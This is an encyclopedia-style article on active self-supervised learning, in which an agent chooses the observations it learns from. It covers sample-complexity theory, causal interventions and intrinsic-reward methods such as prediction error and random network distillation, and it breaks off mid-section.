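# Active self-supervised learning, in which an agent chooses the data it learns from

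## What it means for a learner to choose its own data

Active self-supervised learning is machine learning in which an agent acts to obtain observations that improve its own predictions. It grew out of self-supervised learning, in which a model trains without human labels by predicting one part of its input from another. In ordinary self-supervised learning, people assemble the training data beforehand. An active learner instead determines what it will see next through its own movement, as an infant or a robot arm does when it picks up a cup and turns it over. Researchers still dispute how much a machine gains from choosing its own data.

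### Learning from data that other people chose

In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) cut each photograph into 196 square patches, hid 75% of them at random, and trained a neural network to fill in the missing pixels from the remaining 49. The loss, which training minimises, was the squared difference between the predicted and real pixels in the hidden patches. They hid so much because photographs are repetitive. With only a few patches missing, a network can extend colours and textures from neighbouring patches and learn little about what the picture shows. After this training, they kept only the part of the network that encodes the picture and trained it further on labelled photographs. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the large version reached 84.9% accuracy, against 82.5% for the same network trained on the labels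 from scratch.

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) hid segments of video clips and trained a network to predict a learned summary of the missing segments rather than their pixels. They chose this target so that training would ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each blade of grass in a field. The training set held 22 million samples, most of them clips from the internet.

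One formula covers both recipes, and Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, set it out. A task generator splits each raw sample x into an input x_in and a target x_tar; for the photographs, these are the visible patches and the hidden ones. Training then searches for the best parameters θ, the adjustable numbers inside the network f:

θ* = argmin over θ of E[ L( f(x_in; θ), x_tar ) ], with x drawn from D

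Here L is the loss, E is an average, and D is the data distribution, meaning which kinds of samples appear in training and how often.

Passive pretraining is this procedure with a D that the learner had no part in choosing. D still matters a great deal, and the people who choose it may take great care. For *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) started from about 17 billion images in public Instagram posts, used automatic clustering to select a balanced 1,689 million, and mixed in smaller sets that suited the intended uses. A model trained on this mixture reached 87.0% accuracy on iNaturalist, a species-recognition test, compared with 70.1% for a model trained on the raw pool. Assran and colleagues likewise tuned by hand how often each video source appeared in training.

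### What changes when the learner can act

For a robot arm at a table, filmed by a camera, each camera frame is an observation and each command to the joints is an action. The arm's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action. Its world model predicts the next frame, or a compressed version of it, from the current frame and the action. If the command is to push a cup left, the predicted frame should show the cup further left. Self-supervised learning is the dominant way to train such models, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). It suits them because the next frame always arrives and serves as the target. A replay buffer stores past frames and actions, and the arm's models draw their training examples from it. The agent also computes an intrinsic reward from its own learning, with no external task. The simplest example is the size of the world model's error.

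Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) built this whole loop in simulation in *Learning to See through Action* and called it DySCOVER. A fixed camera films an arm with a human-like hand. The scene has no objects at first, so only the arm moves. Ten copies of the scene run in parallel for 400 steps each, which yields 4,000 new transitions (a frame, an action and the next frame). The policy earns reward for new frames that the vision model reproduces badly and for those that the world model failed to predict. The policy trains on these new transitions, then the vision model and the world model train on examples from a buffer of up to 200,000 frames, and the next cycle starts with the updated models. Once a movement becomes easy to predict, it earns little reward, and the policy shifts towards others.

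In the formula, D now depends on the policy, and this difference is the subject of active self-supervised learning. Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, trained a simulated agent that could move around a virtual playroom and push the objects in it. They pointed out that its training batches were the agent's own history rather than samples from a fixed distribution, so the usual statistical account of learning does not apply.

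If the arm only had to minimise its average loss over the data it collects, it could hold still, since every frame would look like the last and the loss would fall to almost nothing. *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by specifying a separate validation distribution. The agent gathers its own training data, but its goal is a low loss on the validation data with as few samples as possible. The paper also treats the model's current parameters and the agent's full observation history as part of the agent's state, because the value of an observation depends on what the model already predicts well. The hundredth identical push of a cup is less useful than the first.

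A model can learn passively from data that include actions. After a first stage of training on video, Assran and colleagues trained an action-conditioned world model on less than 62 hours of robot recordings from an existing dataset, Droid, and used the model to plan the movements of real robot arms. This training was passive because the model's predictions had no influence on what the robots in the recordings did.

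### Methods that look similar

"Active learning" on its own usually means choosing which examples people should label, to save money on labeling. For example, a program might have 10,000 existing photographs of the table and pick the two hundred for which a human label would help most. The self-supervised arm needs no human labels, but it has to move to collect its data.

Curriculum methods put a fixed dataset into a helpful order, typically easy examples first. They can change when the learner sees a clip of a falling cup, but they cannot add a clip that the dataset lacks.

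Reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves through trial and reward, is harder to distinguish from active self-supervised learning, which borrows its tools. Zarifis and colleagues train their policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The difference is the source of the reward. An arm rewarded for putting the cup on a shelf also shapes its own data, but it may learn no predictive model, and once it can shelve the cup it has no reason to touch the spoon. If engineers add a world model to this arm and train the model on whatever data the shelving produces, the result is goal-directed self-supervised learning, in which the agent pursues a task and the training data is a by-product.

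*OnlineWM* (2026), a method for training world models inside a simulator, is a borderline case of a learner choosing its own data. The simulator plays out several randomly drawn action sequences from the same moment, and the model trains on one of them, chosen to pair visually demanding scenes with easier actions and simple scenes with harder ones. As in active self-supervised learning, the choice depends on what the model finds difficult, but the model picks among random proposals and does not learn to make better ones.

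### From active perception to curious machines

The idea that animals actively perceive the world is older than any of these programs. The psychologist James J. Gibson, who had worked with trainee pilots during the Second World War, proposed in 1950 that a moving observer's path determines which features of a place it can perceive, and that the observer controls the path. He went on to develop an ecological theory that ties perception to an animal's engagement with a real environment, and his 1966 book *The Senses Considered as Perceptual Systems* is part of that work.

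Engineers came to the idea through cameras. *Revisiting Active Perception* (Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos, 2016) traces the field back to a 1970 dissertation by J. Martin Tenenbaum, in which a computer adjusted the camera's settings as part of recognising what was in view. A year later, Harry Barrow and Robin Popplestone suggested that a vision system might walk round an object, or better still prod it, but they offered no method. Ruzena Bajcsy turned the idea into a research programme. In her report *Active Perception* (1988), she objected that machine perception had mostly meant static analysis of passively sampled data, and wrote, "We do not just see, we look." She defined the problem as controlling how a system acquires data, based on how the system has interpreted the data so far.

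Bajcsy wanted a better view of the scene at hand. An arm built to her plan would move its camera around a bowl to find the knife behind it, then stop, whether or not the system had become any better at finding knives. In active self-supervised learning, the agent looks in order to improve as a learner. Schmidhuber made this the goal in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991). He joined a controller to a world model and defined curiosity as "the desire to improve a predictor of the reactions of an environment". Earlier systems had often trained their world models by random search, which he objected wastes time on parts of the world that the model already predicts and on parts where it will never improve. He rewarded the controller for changes in the model's reliability, using formulas that matter most when the world is noisy. He tested it in a toy world of 100 states, where some reactions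 were random and others followed rules. On the reactions that followed rules, the curious agent's error fell up to ten times faster than under random search.

### Systems A, B and M

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik brought these lines of research together in March 2026. They object that current AI systems do not learn by themselves. Engineers collect and filter the data, choose the losses and order the training stages, and after deployment the model learns "essentially nothing".

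They start from two kinds of learning. System A learns from observation by building a statistical or predictive model of its input, as in the examples of masked photographs and clips described above. It scales well, but somebody has to supply the data distribution and the task generator, and the system cannot decide what to acquire next. Because it only observes, it also has trouble telling causes from correlations. System B learns from action, using feedback to adjust what it does, as a child does when learning to walk. It can discover new solutions, but it needs a great many trials and a well-specified reward.

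System A can give System B compact descriptions of the world, a world model to plan with, and prediction errors that serve as intrinsic reward. B can in turn get better data for A, and Dupoux and colleagues distinguish two ways it can do this. In active self-supervised learning, B directly optimises A's predictive objective, for instance by turning the eyes or head towards whatever A predicts badly or is just learning to predict. In goal-directed self-supervised learning, B optimises its own task reward and A trains on the resulting experience, which may not be ideal for A's loss but is rich and relevant to the task.

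Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, objects that this version of active learning captures too little of Gibson's idea to count as Gibsonian. He argues that B only selects from a sensory stream whose distribution is already fixed, whereas for Gibson, movement reveals things that nobody could have listed beforehand. The objection is strong for the example of turning the eyes but weaker for an arm that knocks over a cup and exposes its underside. Dupoux and colleagues extend their definition to such interventions, though in a single sentence.

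System M, for meta-control, would switch between the two. It would monitor a few summary signals, such as prediction error, uncertainty or a robot's energy level, and open and close data pathways in response, without handling images or motor commands itself. With the arm at the table, M might end the pushing when the world model stops improving, have A learn from watching a person stack plates, and later replay stored episodes. Dupoux and colleagues propose to hardwire M's rules, which they would find with an evolution-like search that scores whole simulated lifetimes and keeps the rules that work. They acknowledge that each lifetime counts as only one data point and that the search would need millions.

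The full scheme has not been built. Its proposers write that they "can only offer a blueprint", report no experiments, and judge that fully autonomous learners of broad scope are "probably decades away". *TFGN* (2026), the first reported attempt to implement the scheme at the scale of a large language model, describes its implementation as Systems A and M alone. The network's prediction error governs which training updates it makes. Because it has no System B, it provides little evidence about agents that collect their own observations.

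### Better than what, on what, at what price

The case for letting a learner choose its data therefore depends on separate experiments with very different designs. Three questions help in interpreting them.

The measured benefit of choosing data depends on the baseline. Zarifis and colleagues report that their full method cut the vision model's reconstruction error by 14.5% compared with a curiosity-driven policy rewarded for visual novelty, and by about 32% compared with random movement. Neither comparison tests the method against passive pretraining on a large curated dataset or against a yoked learner, which receives exactly the data that another learner chose.

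What the experimenters measure matters just as much. They rendered 3,000 images of the arm in random poses, in the same simulated scene, and scored how closely each vision model could redraw them. That is a fair test of whether the arm had seen enough of its own range of movement, but not of whether it could lift a cup or recognise one in another room. Assran and colleagues gave their passively trained model a more practical test, using pick-and-place tasks on real arms in two laboratories where they had collected no training data.

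Finally, the gain should be weighed against the amount of interaction it required. The DySCOVER comparison ran for 10 million simulated steps, which would take one physical arm about 278 hours, or more than eleven days of continuous operation, at ten actions a second. The robot stage of V-JEPA 2 used under 62 hours of recordings, although it also drew on a million hours of video that other people had filmed. The total should include interaction that never reaches the training set. In *OnlineWM*, the simulator plays out every candidate sequence and the model trains on one. This is practical in simulation because the simulator can return to the same moment repeatedly, but a real arm that has knocked a cup off the table cannot go back and try the other pushes.

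## Why acting can teach more than watching, and when it cannot

Each push takes time and wears down a physical robot arm. The simplest argument for letting the arm choose its pushes is that it may learn the same thing from far fewer of them.

### Ten pushes or two thousand

A robot has to learn how far it can push a block along a table before the block falls off the far edge. Push lengths range from 0, where the block doesn't move, to 1, where it certainly falls. The block stays on the table unless the push is longer than some unknown length w between 0 and 1. Someone puts the block back at the start after each push. The robot has to find w to within 1/1000 of the scale.

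A robot that chooses its pushes starts in the middle, at 0.5. If the block falls, the edge lies between 0 and 0.5, and the next push goes to 0.25. If the block stays, the next push goes to 0.75. Each push halves the interval that must contain the edge, so after k pushes the interval is 1/2^k wide. Ten pushes are enough to narrow it to 1/1,024.

If somebody else draws the push lengths at random, the robot knows after n pushes only that the edge lies between the longest push that left the block on the table and the shortest push that dropped it. The nearest pushes on either side of w are each about 1/n away on average, so the interval is about 2/n wide and shrinks to 1/1000 only after roughly 2,000 pushes. For a 95% chance of an interval that narrow, the robot needs about 4,700. Planning the pushes in advance helps a little, because 999 evenly spaced pushes guarantee the result, but that is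 still a hundred times the ten that a chooser needs. The chooser's advantage comes from using the outcome of each push to pick the next one, and it grows with the precision required. To find the edge to within a millionth, a chooser needs 20 pushes and a random pusher needs about two million.

*Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) starts from the same problem in abstract form. It concerns active learning in the usual sense, where the aim is to use fewer labels. The mathematics also applies to the robot, which aims to use fewer pushes, because the outcome of each push, "fell" or "stayed", serves as its label. To reach an error of at most ε on this problem, the learner needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε if they are random and to log(1/ε) if it chooses them, which theorists call an exponential improvement.

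### Questions that cannot be halved

The trick works because every push, whatever its outcome, eliminates half of the remaining possibilities. Many questions can't be halved this way. For example, the robot might instead be looking for a pressure switch under the tabletop that covers 1/1000 of the scale and lights a lamp when the block stops on it. A push that misses rules out only one of 1,000 possible positions. Even with the best strategy, the robot needs about 500 pushes for an even chance of finding the switch, compared with about 700 if it pushes at random.

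If the switch is larger and covers a tenth of the scale, the robot needs about ten random pushes on average to hit it. It can then find each end of the switch by repeated halving, which takes about ten pushes per end, for a total of about thirty. Dasgupta proved the corresponding result for intervals on a line. The agent first has to search blindly, for a time that depends on how rare the interesting outcome is, and then needs few further trials to find the boundaries.

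Dasgupta also found a general measure of how much choosing helps. It is based on all pairs of still-possible answers that differ by more than ε. A test is useful if it is certain to eliminate a good share of those pairs, called ρ, whatever its result. He proved that some targets require at least about 1/ρ labels and that about d/ρ always suffice, where d measures the flexibility of the set of candidate answers. The value of ρ is one half for the table edge but only ε for the tiny switch, where choosing takes about 1/ε labels, as random learning does. The method behind the upper bound checks so many pairs that Dasgupta himself called it "hopelessly intractable", so the result shows what is possible but doesn't provide a usable program.

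The value of acting also depends on what the learner can physically do. If the robot could lay a board over half of the table at once, each test would halve the possible positions of the tiny switch, and ten tests would find it. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) studies a similar mathematical problem, in which the learner may test any point, including extreme ones far from typical data. Extreme tests can expose a rare outcome quickly when there is no noise, but with noise the learner must search blindly. That search takes about 1/p tests, where p is the share of cases with the rare outcome, or 1/ε if that is smaller.

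### What noise does to the gain

Suppose the robot's sensor misreports one fall in ten and one stay in ten. The robot can push seven times at each length and take the majority result. That result is wrong about 0.3% of the time, so ten halvings take 70 pushes and succeed about 97% of the time. Kääriäinen (2006), in *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case*, proved more generally that any active learning method for noiseless problems can be adapted to errors whose rate stays safely below one half, without losing the exponential saving. He doubted, though, that this kind of noise is any more realistic than no noise.

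Friction reduces the advantage of choosing. Suppose the same push sends the block slightly different distances, so that the chance of a fall rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a tenth of the range of push lengths. The robot wants to find the midpoint of that rise with a typical error of 1/1000 of the full range. Near the midpoint, the block is about as likely to fall as not, so each push gives an uncertain result. If the robot spreads n pushes evenly over the rise, the variance of its estimate is 0.1²/(6n), because the variance of a single outcome averages 1/6 there. Setting this equal to (1/1000)² gives about 1,700 pushes. If the robot instead spreads its pushes evenly over the full range, it needs about 17,000, because nine in ten fall where the outcome is certain. Choosing still reduces the number of pushes by a factor of ten, but that factor does not grow as the required precision increases.

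The general bounds follow the same pattern. Let η be the error rate of the best rule available to the learner, and let ε now be the extra error it will accept on top of η. On noisy problems, a learner given random examples needs on the order of d·η/ε² labels. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) credits Kääriäinen and later authors with a lower bound of about d·η²/ε² for a learner that chooses which examples to have labeled. Both figures grow as 1/ε², so the exponential saving is gone and, ignoring constants, choosing might cut the labels by a factor of about 1/η. That is a hundredfold if the best rule errs 1% of the time, but only about threefold if it errs 30% of the time.

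For years nobody knew whether every learning problem offered even this much, because the known methods carried an extra penalty that could cancel the gain. Hanneke's *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (2025) removed that penalty from the leading term of the bound for every class of rules. According to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), the exponential gains typically appear only for relatively simple sets of rules, such as linear classifiers, and under favourable noise. A neural network that predicts camera frames from an arm's movements satisfies neither condition, so these theorems give a robotics engineer good reason to expect some saving but little idea of its size.

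### Which lever moves the other

In the block example a random pusher gets the right answer eventually. Some questions have no answer in watched data at all.

A toy box has a red lever and a blue lever connected by a hidden mechanism. Each time the box shakes, each lever settles up or down. A robot looks at thousands of photographs of the settled box. Both levers are up in 45% of them, both are down in 45%, only the red lever is up in 5%, and only the blue lever is up in 5%. The mechanism might set the red lever at random and copy its position to the blue one, failing one time in ten. It might instead set the blue lever at random and copy its position to the red one, with the same failure rate. These two mechanisms give every possible set of photographs the same probability, so more photographs cannot help the robot tell which one is in the box.

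Now the robot holds the red lever up, shakes the box and looks at the blue one. If red drives blue, blue will be up 90% of the time. If blue drives red, blue will be up half the time. After about a dozen shakes, one mechanism will typically be a hundred times as likely as the other. Holding the red lever helps because whatever normally moves it no longer can, so if the two levers are still linked, red must be affecting blue.

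Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many such experiments a learner needs for N variables. If it can randomise only one variable at a time, it needs N − 1 in the worst case. If it can randomise any number at once, log₂(N) + 1, rounded down, is enough. For example, eight levers can be numbered from 0 to 7 in three-digit binary. The first experiment randomises the levers whose first digit is 1, the second those whose second digit is 1, and the third those whose third digit is 1. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for each pair of levers some experiment randomises one and leaves the other free, which is what a test of direction requires. A fourth round of plain observation then shows which pairs are linked. Eight levers therefore take four experiments instead of seven, and 1,024 levers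 take eleven instead of 1,023.

The number of levers a robot can randomise at once also matters. With sixteen levers, a robot that can randomise one at a time needs 15 experiments, one that can randomise two needs 11, and one with no limit needs 5.

These counts apply when there are no feedback loops, nothing outside the listed variables affects two of them, and each experiment yields its statistical relationships exactly, as if from unlimited data. The second condition is the most likely to fail. If a hidden spring jolts both levers, holding the red one leaves blue up half the time, just as it does when blue drives red. To detect the spring, the robot would also have to hold the blue lever and find that red does not respond.

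Watching can sometimes reveal what causes what. If the positions of the red and blue levers are independent and a third, green lever depends on both, red and blue will look unrelated across all the photographs. They will look related among the photographs where green is up. Under the same assumptions, only one arrangement of causes produces that pattern. Video can also help where still photographs cannot, if one lever visibly moves before the other.

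The causal argument supports interventions, but it matters much less who chooses them. The binary scheme for eight levers can be planned before the first shake, and Eberhardt and colleagues note that for single-lever experiments, adapting to earlier results cannot improve the worst case. A model can also learn from recordings of another robot's interventions, as V-JEPA 2 did in its second stage, if the recordings include the commands and the operators were not reacting to something outside the frame.

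### Places that a fixed plan never reaches

An agent learns nothing from recorded actions about a situation that the recordings never reach. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses a construction based on a combination lock to show how severe this problem can be.

Suppose a box has ten nested covers, each with four buttons. The right button opens the next cover, and a wrong one ends the attempt. On the last cover, the right button delivers either a prize or a penalty, and the learner has to find out which. A passive learner must commit in advance to a logging policy, a rule for pressing buttons, possibly at random, that does not change as results come in. For any such rule, there is a box where the right button on each cover is the one the rule presses least often, with a probability of at most 1/4. An attempt on that box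 gets all ten right with a probability of at most (1/4)^10, or about one in a million, so the learner needs on the order of a million attempts to see the outcome of the last press once.

An active learner tries the buttons on the first cover until it opens, remembers the button that worked, and moves on to the second cover. Each cover takes at most four attempts, and the whole box takes at most forty.

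For problems with S states, A actions per state and episodes of H steps, Xiao and colleagues proved that a passive learner needs on the order of A^min(S−1, H)/ε² episodes to find a policy within ε of the best, even with the best possible logging policy. They also proved a nearly matching upper bound. The exponent is the smaller of S−1 and H, so the number of episodes needed is exponentially large only when there are many states and the episodes are long. In a one-step problem, such as choosing among four buttons that each give an immediate reward, passive and active collection are about equally good.

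Xiao and colleagues proved that the exponential bound still applies when the learner starts from a good policy. A policy that already collects nearly the best possible reward may still almost never open the last cover, and a learner that wants to improve on it has to find out what is there. Xiao and colleagues also noted that nearly all the successes of learning from fixed data had come from benchmarks that used data from a noisy version of a near-optimal policy, which they considered an unrealistic way to gather data.

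The bound disappears if an engineer can set the box to any stage and press any button there, because forty presses chosen in advance would then reveal everything. The difficulty is therefore in reaching a state through a sequence of actions. Simulators avoid this difficulty to the extent that they can start in any state, and a large video collection may avoid some of it because many people have already reached many different states.

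The lock is a worst case, and few household tasks are that hard, but some come close. To see inside a closed jar, an arm must grip the lid, hold the jar still, twist and lift, and random movements will almost never do all four in order. Whether this matters for a self-supervised learner depends on what people will use its model for. If nobody will ask it about the insides of jars, missing them does no harm.

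Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an agent can explore without a task and later compute a good policy for any task it is given, using only the data it has already collected. For each state and time step, the agent first uses an existing reinforcement learning algorithm to learn to be in that state at that step. It then runs policies drawn at random from all those it has learned and records what happens. From these records it estimates how each action changes the state, and it uses the resulting simple world model to plan for each task.

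Some states are almost unreachable, such as one that even the best policy enters once in a million episodes. Jin and colleagues let the agent neglect these, since they can hardly affect the outcome of any task. For every other state, they guarantee that the dataset includes each action often enough relative to the most that any policy could take it there. Exploration takes on the order of H⁵·S²·A/ε² episodes, plus smaller terms, and later algorithms reduced the dependence on H, as *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes. If the box had twenty covers instead of ten, the passive learner would need a trillion attempts instead of a million, whereas doubling both S and H multiplies the leading term of the exploration bound by 128.

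Jin and colleagues showed that any agent exploring without knowing its task needs about S times as many episodes as one that knows its reward in advance, where S is the number of states. Their result also assumes that the agent can recognise each state and count its visits. A robot arm that sees through a camera almost never gets exactly the same image twice, so it cannot count visits until another model groups the images into states.

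### How much of an action's effect the data contain

A dataset can cover every position of a cup on a table and still teach a model nothing about pushing it, if the push is always the same for a given position. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (Bateman, Yin and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this observation as a theorem about controllability, which is how faithfully a world model's predictions change when the action changes.

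They begin with a score for the model. It is the model's prediction error when it does not know the action, minus its error when it does. A model that ignores actions scores zero. The theorem compares this score with a property of the data, the mutual information between the action A and the next state S′, given the current state S:

I(A; S′ | S) = E[ KL( p(s′ | s, a) ‖ p_π(s′ | s) ) ]

Here p(s′ | s, a) is the true distribution of next states after action a in state s, and p_π(s′ | s) is that distribution averaged over the actions the policy π takes in s. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The formula therefore measures how much the next state depends on which action the policy takes. By Theorem 1, no model's score on the same states and policy can exceed this quantity.

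The proof is based on how well an observer can guess which push the cup received, given its position before and after. Bateman and colleagues show that the mutual information minus the model's score equals the average KL divergence between the best possible guess and the guess that the model implies. A KL divergence is never negative, so the score cannot exceed the mutual information. The proof requires only that the errors involved have finite averages.

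For a cup that an arm can push left or right, the values in bits come out as follows:

| How the arm behaves | What the cup does | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Always pushes left | Moves as pushed | 0 |
| Pushes left 99% of the time | Moves as pushed | 0.08 |
| Pushes left or right equally often | Moves as pushed | 1 |
| Pushes left or right equally often | Moves the wrong way one time in ten | 0.53 |
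| Pushes left or right equally often | Is glued down and never moves | 0 |

The first row describes an expert operator who always pushes the cup left from a given position. Averaging over the operator's actions changes nothing, so the two distributions in the formula are identical and the cap is zero. A hundred thousand more demonstrations of the same kind would not raise it. A model trained on them can predict that the cup moves left without using the command, and it may still predict that when the command is to push right.

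A score of zero on the expert's data does not show that a model ignores commands. A perfect simulator would also score zero there, because knowing the action adds nothing to the prediction. Training on such data does not favor the perfect model over one that ignores commands. A model could still learn about right pushes from elsewhere, for instance from demonstrations with a different cup, or from a built-in assumption that pushes in opposite directions have opposite effects. Bateman and colleagues allow for this, since they claim that the data must show the consequences unless extra assumptions let a model extrapolate. The cap is only an upper limit, and a weak model may fall far short of it even on excellent data.

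The third row shows that an arm can get a full bit by choosing its actions with a coin toss. The theorem, like the causal argument, supports varying the actions, which an arm can do at random. Choice matters when there are many possible actions and most of them, like shoving a glued cup, do nothing. This is why Bateman and colleagues later built an algorithm that seeks out informative actions. Unlike information gain, which is the reduction in the model's own uncertainty, the mutual information in the theorem does not fall as the model learns, so the five-hundredth left-or-right push still carries one bit.

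### When choosing adds little

If the factory in the block example already has a log of 100,000 pushes with the same block on the same table, spread over the whole scale, the interval around the edge is already about 1/50,000 wide, and the robot need not push at all. Even without such a log, ten chosen pushes cost less than two thousand random ones only if each chosen push costs less than 200 times as much as a random one. People have already taken billions of photographs, and a training program can read them at almost no cost. A robot that took one useful picture a second would need more than fifty years to match the 1,689 million images selected for DINOv3.

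A large log can still have poor coverage. If every push in the factory's log stopped short of 0.6, the edge could lie anywhere in the remaining two fifths, and a billion more pushes of the same kind would not narrow it down. The robot would still need nine chosen pushes, compared with ten without the log.

In principle, a chooser never needs more data than a random learner, because it can always copy what the random learner does. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) includes a formal version of this argument. The guarantee covers the best possible chooser, but actual choosers rely on imperfect estimates of what they have yet to learn, so they can do worse than random. Suppose a robot is programmed to assume that the edge lies in the last tenth of the scale, so it tests only there. If the edge is at 0.3, the block falls every time, and after ten pushes the robot has learned only that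 the edge is somewhere in the first nine tenths. Ten random pushes would have narrowed the range to a width of about 0.18 on average.

Bias can do more harm in the combination lock. Xiao and colleagues proved that, among rules fixed in advance, pressing every button with equal probability gives the best worst-case performance. If a rule presses one button 97% of the time and the other three 1% each, there is a ten-cover box that it opens once in 10^20 attempts, compared with once in a million for uniform pressing. A bias towards the right buttons would help, but to choose that bias the learner would already have to know most of what it is trying to learn.

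Random behaviour can beat purposeful data collection when the environment is small enough for random behaviour to cover it. In a simulated maze of four rooms, Bateman and colleagues got their best world models from uniformly random actions in episodes that started at uniformly random positions. Random actions did much worse when every episode started at the same position.

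## Scoring observations by surprise, disagreement and expected information

An agent that chooses its own data has to estimate how much it would learn from each observation. Researchers have proposed several ways to score observations, and these lead to different choices even on a very small problem.

Suppose a box has a lamp and two buttons that a robot arm can press. Button A lights the lamp red or green at random with equal probability, and the arm's model already includes this. Button B always produces the same colour, but the arm hasn't learned which. B gave red on four out of five similar boxes, so the model assigns red a probability of 80%. Pressing B once would reveal its colour, but pressing A any number of times would teach the arm nothing.

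### Prediction error

Schmidhuber first proposed, in a 1991 paper, to reward an agent for the size of its world model's error, and only later turned to rewarding improvements in the model, according to Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*. The reward is the squared difference between the predicted next state ŝ′ and the real one s′:

r = ‖ŝ′ − s′‖²

For the box, let red count as 1 and green as 0. The best prediction for button A is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 whether the lamp turns red or green. The best prediction for B is 0.8, which gives a squared error of 0.04 if the lamp turns red and 0.64 if it turns green, or 0.16 on average. An arm that follows prediction error therefore presses A. One press of B would reduce its error to zero, but the error on A would stay at 0.25 however many times the arm pressed it. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after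 a screen of static that never becomes predictable.

Scoring observations by prediction error takes almost no extra computation, because the world model already needs that error for its own training, but the agent can compute the score only after acting. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of prediction error, of which only the first is a reason to collect more data: the model has seen too few similar examples, the outcome is random, the model lacks the necessary information or capacity, or training has failed to find a good fit.

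Cameras add a further problem, because the squared error weights every pixel equally. A shadow that sweeps across the table changes far more pixels than a nudge to a cup does. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, gave the example of leaves moving in a breeze. Nobody can predict where each leaf will be, and it makes no difference to the agent. They therefore measured the error on features, a list of 288 numbers that a network φ computes from the camera frames. A second network predicts the next features from the current ones and the action, and the reward is

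r = c · ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where φ̂(s′) is the prediction, φ(s′) is the actual result and c is a scaling constant.

If φ were trained only to reduce this error, it could assign the same numbers to every frame and the error would be zero everywhere. Pathak and colleagues instead trained φ to predict which action the agent had taken between two successive observations. To tell a left push from a right push, the features must record where the cup is, but they don't need to record the leaves, which don't help identify the push.

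They tested this in a nine-room maze in the video game Doom, where the agent earned a single point for reaching a vest. When white noise covered 40% of the image, the agent with learned features achieved a perfect score, while an agent that predicted pixels did much worse than it had without the noise. Without the noise, when both agents started about 350 steps from the vest, the agent with learned features reached it in two of three runs and the pixel agent never did.

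Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to represent both what the agent controls and what can affect it, such as a car with another driver. Predicting the agent's action ensures only the first, because seeing an approaching car doesn't help predict which way the agent steered. The features don't help with button A either. If B always gives red, the arm must have pressed A whenever the lamp is green, so the features have to include the lamp's colour, and the coin toss is still as unpredictable as before.

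### Novelty

Novelty scores reward observations that are rare in the agent's experience, without using the world model. The classic version gives a bonus of 1/n(s) or 1/√n(s), where n(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s, including this one. Under the second formula, the first press of either button earns 1 and the fourth earns 0.5, so the arm divides its presses evenly between A and B. This is better than pressing A forever, but it wastes half of the presses.

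Counting visits is practical only when there are few states. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulated walking robot whose state and commands together take 26 numbers. Even with only ten bins for each number, a table of visits would need 10²⁶ entries. Pseudo-counts avoid the table by using a density model, which estimates how probable each observation is. If the model assigns probability ρ to an observation before training on it once more and ρ′ afterwards, the pseudo-count is ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ). For example, if an observation occurred 2 times in the first 100 and the model's estimates match the observed frequencies, ρ is 2/100, ρ′ is 3/101, and the formula gives the actual count, 2. Unlike counts in a table, pseudo-counts can be positive for an observation the agent has never seen, if it resembles familiar ones.

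Density models work poorly on images, however. In *Behavior From the Void*, Liu and Abbeel (2021) let an agent explore for five million steps with a count-based bonus and no task, then gave it tasks to learn. It did no better than an agent that started from scratch, which they attributed to the difficulty of modelling density over pixels.

Burda and colleagues found a cheaper substitute for counting, which they called random network distillation. They took a network f with random weights, never trained it, and trained a second network f̂ to copy its output on the observations that the agent had collected. The bonus for an observation x is the copying error:

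r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Networks usually make smaller errors on inputs similar to their training data, so the error is large for unfamiliar observations. f always gives the same output for the same input, and f̂ can have the same design as f, so randomness in the world and an inadequate model no longer inflate the error directly. On the box, both lamp colours soon become familiar, so the bonus fades for A as well as for B. The method takes one forward pass through the networks per batch of observations, which suits training with many copies of an environment in parallel. Burda and colleagues tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game whose rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. An agent that received only the bonus found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and their best agent, which also received the game's rewards, often found 22. Most of their experiments used about two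 billion frames.

The copying error also depends on how hard the random function is to copy at a particular point, so two equally rare observations can have different bonuses. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to correct this by drawing the target outputs from a normal distribution, which makes it possible to calculate how the bonus will shrink. A deeper limitation is that the bonus depends only on what the agent sees, not on what it did. If the arm has seen an upright cup thousands of times, the bonus for seeing it again is almost zero, even if the arm has never tipped the cup over.

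Liu and Abbeel's own method, active pre-training, scores an observation by its distance from others in the replay buffer. A network turns each frame into a short list of numbers z, and the reward is

r = log( 1 + average distance from z to its k nearest neighbours )

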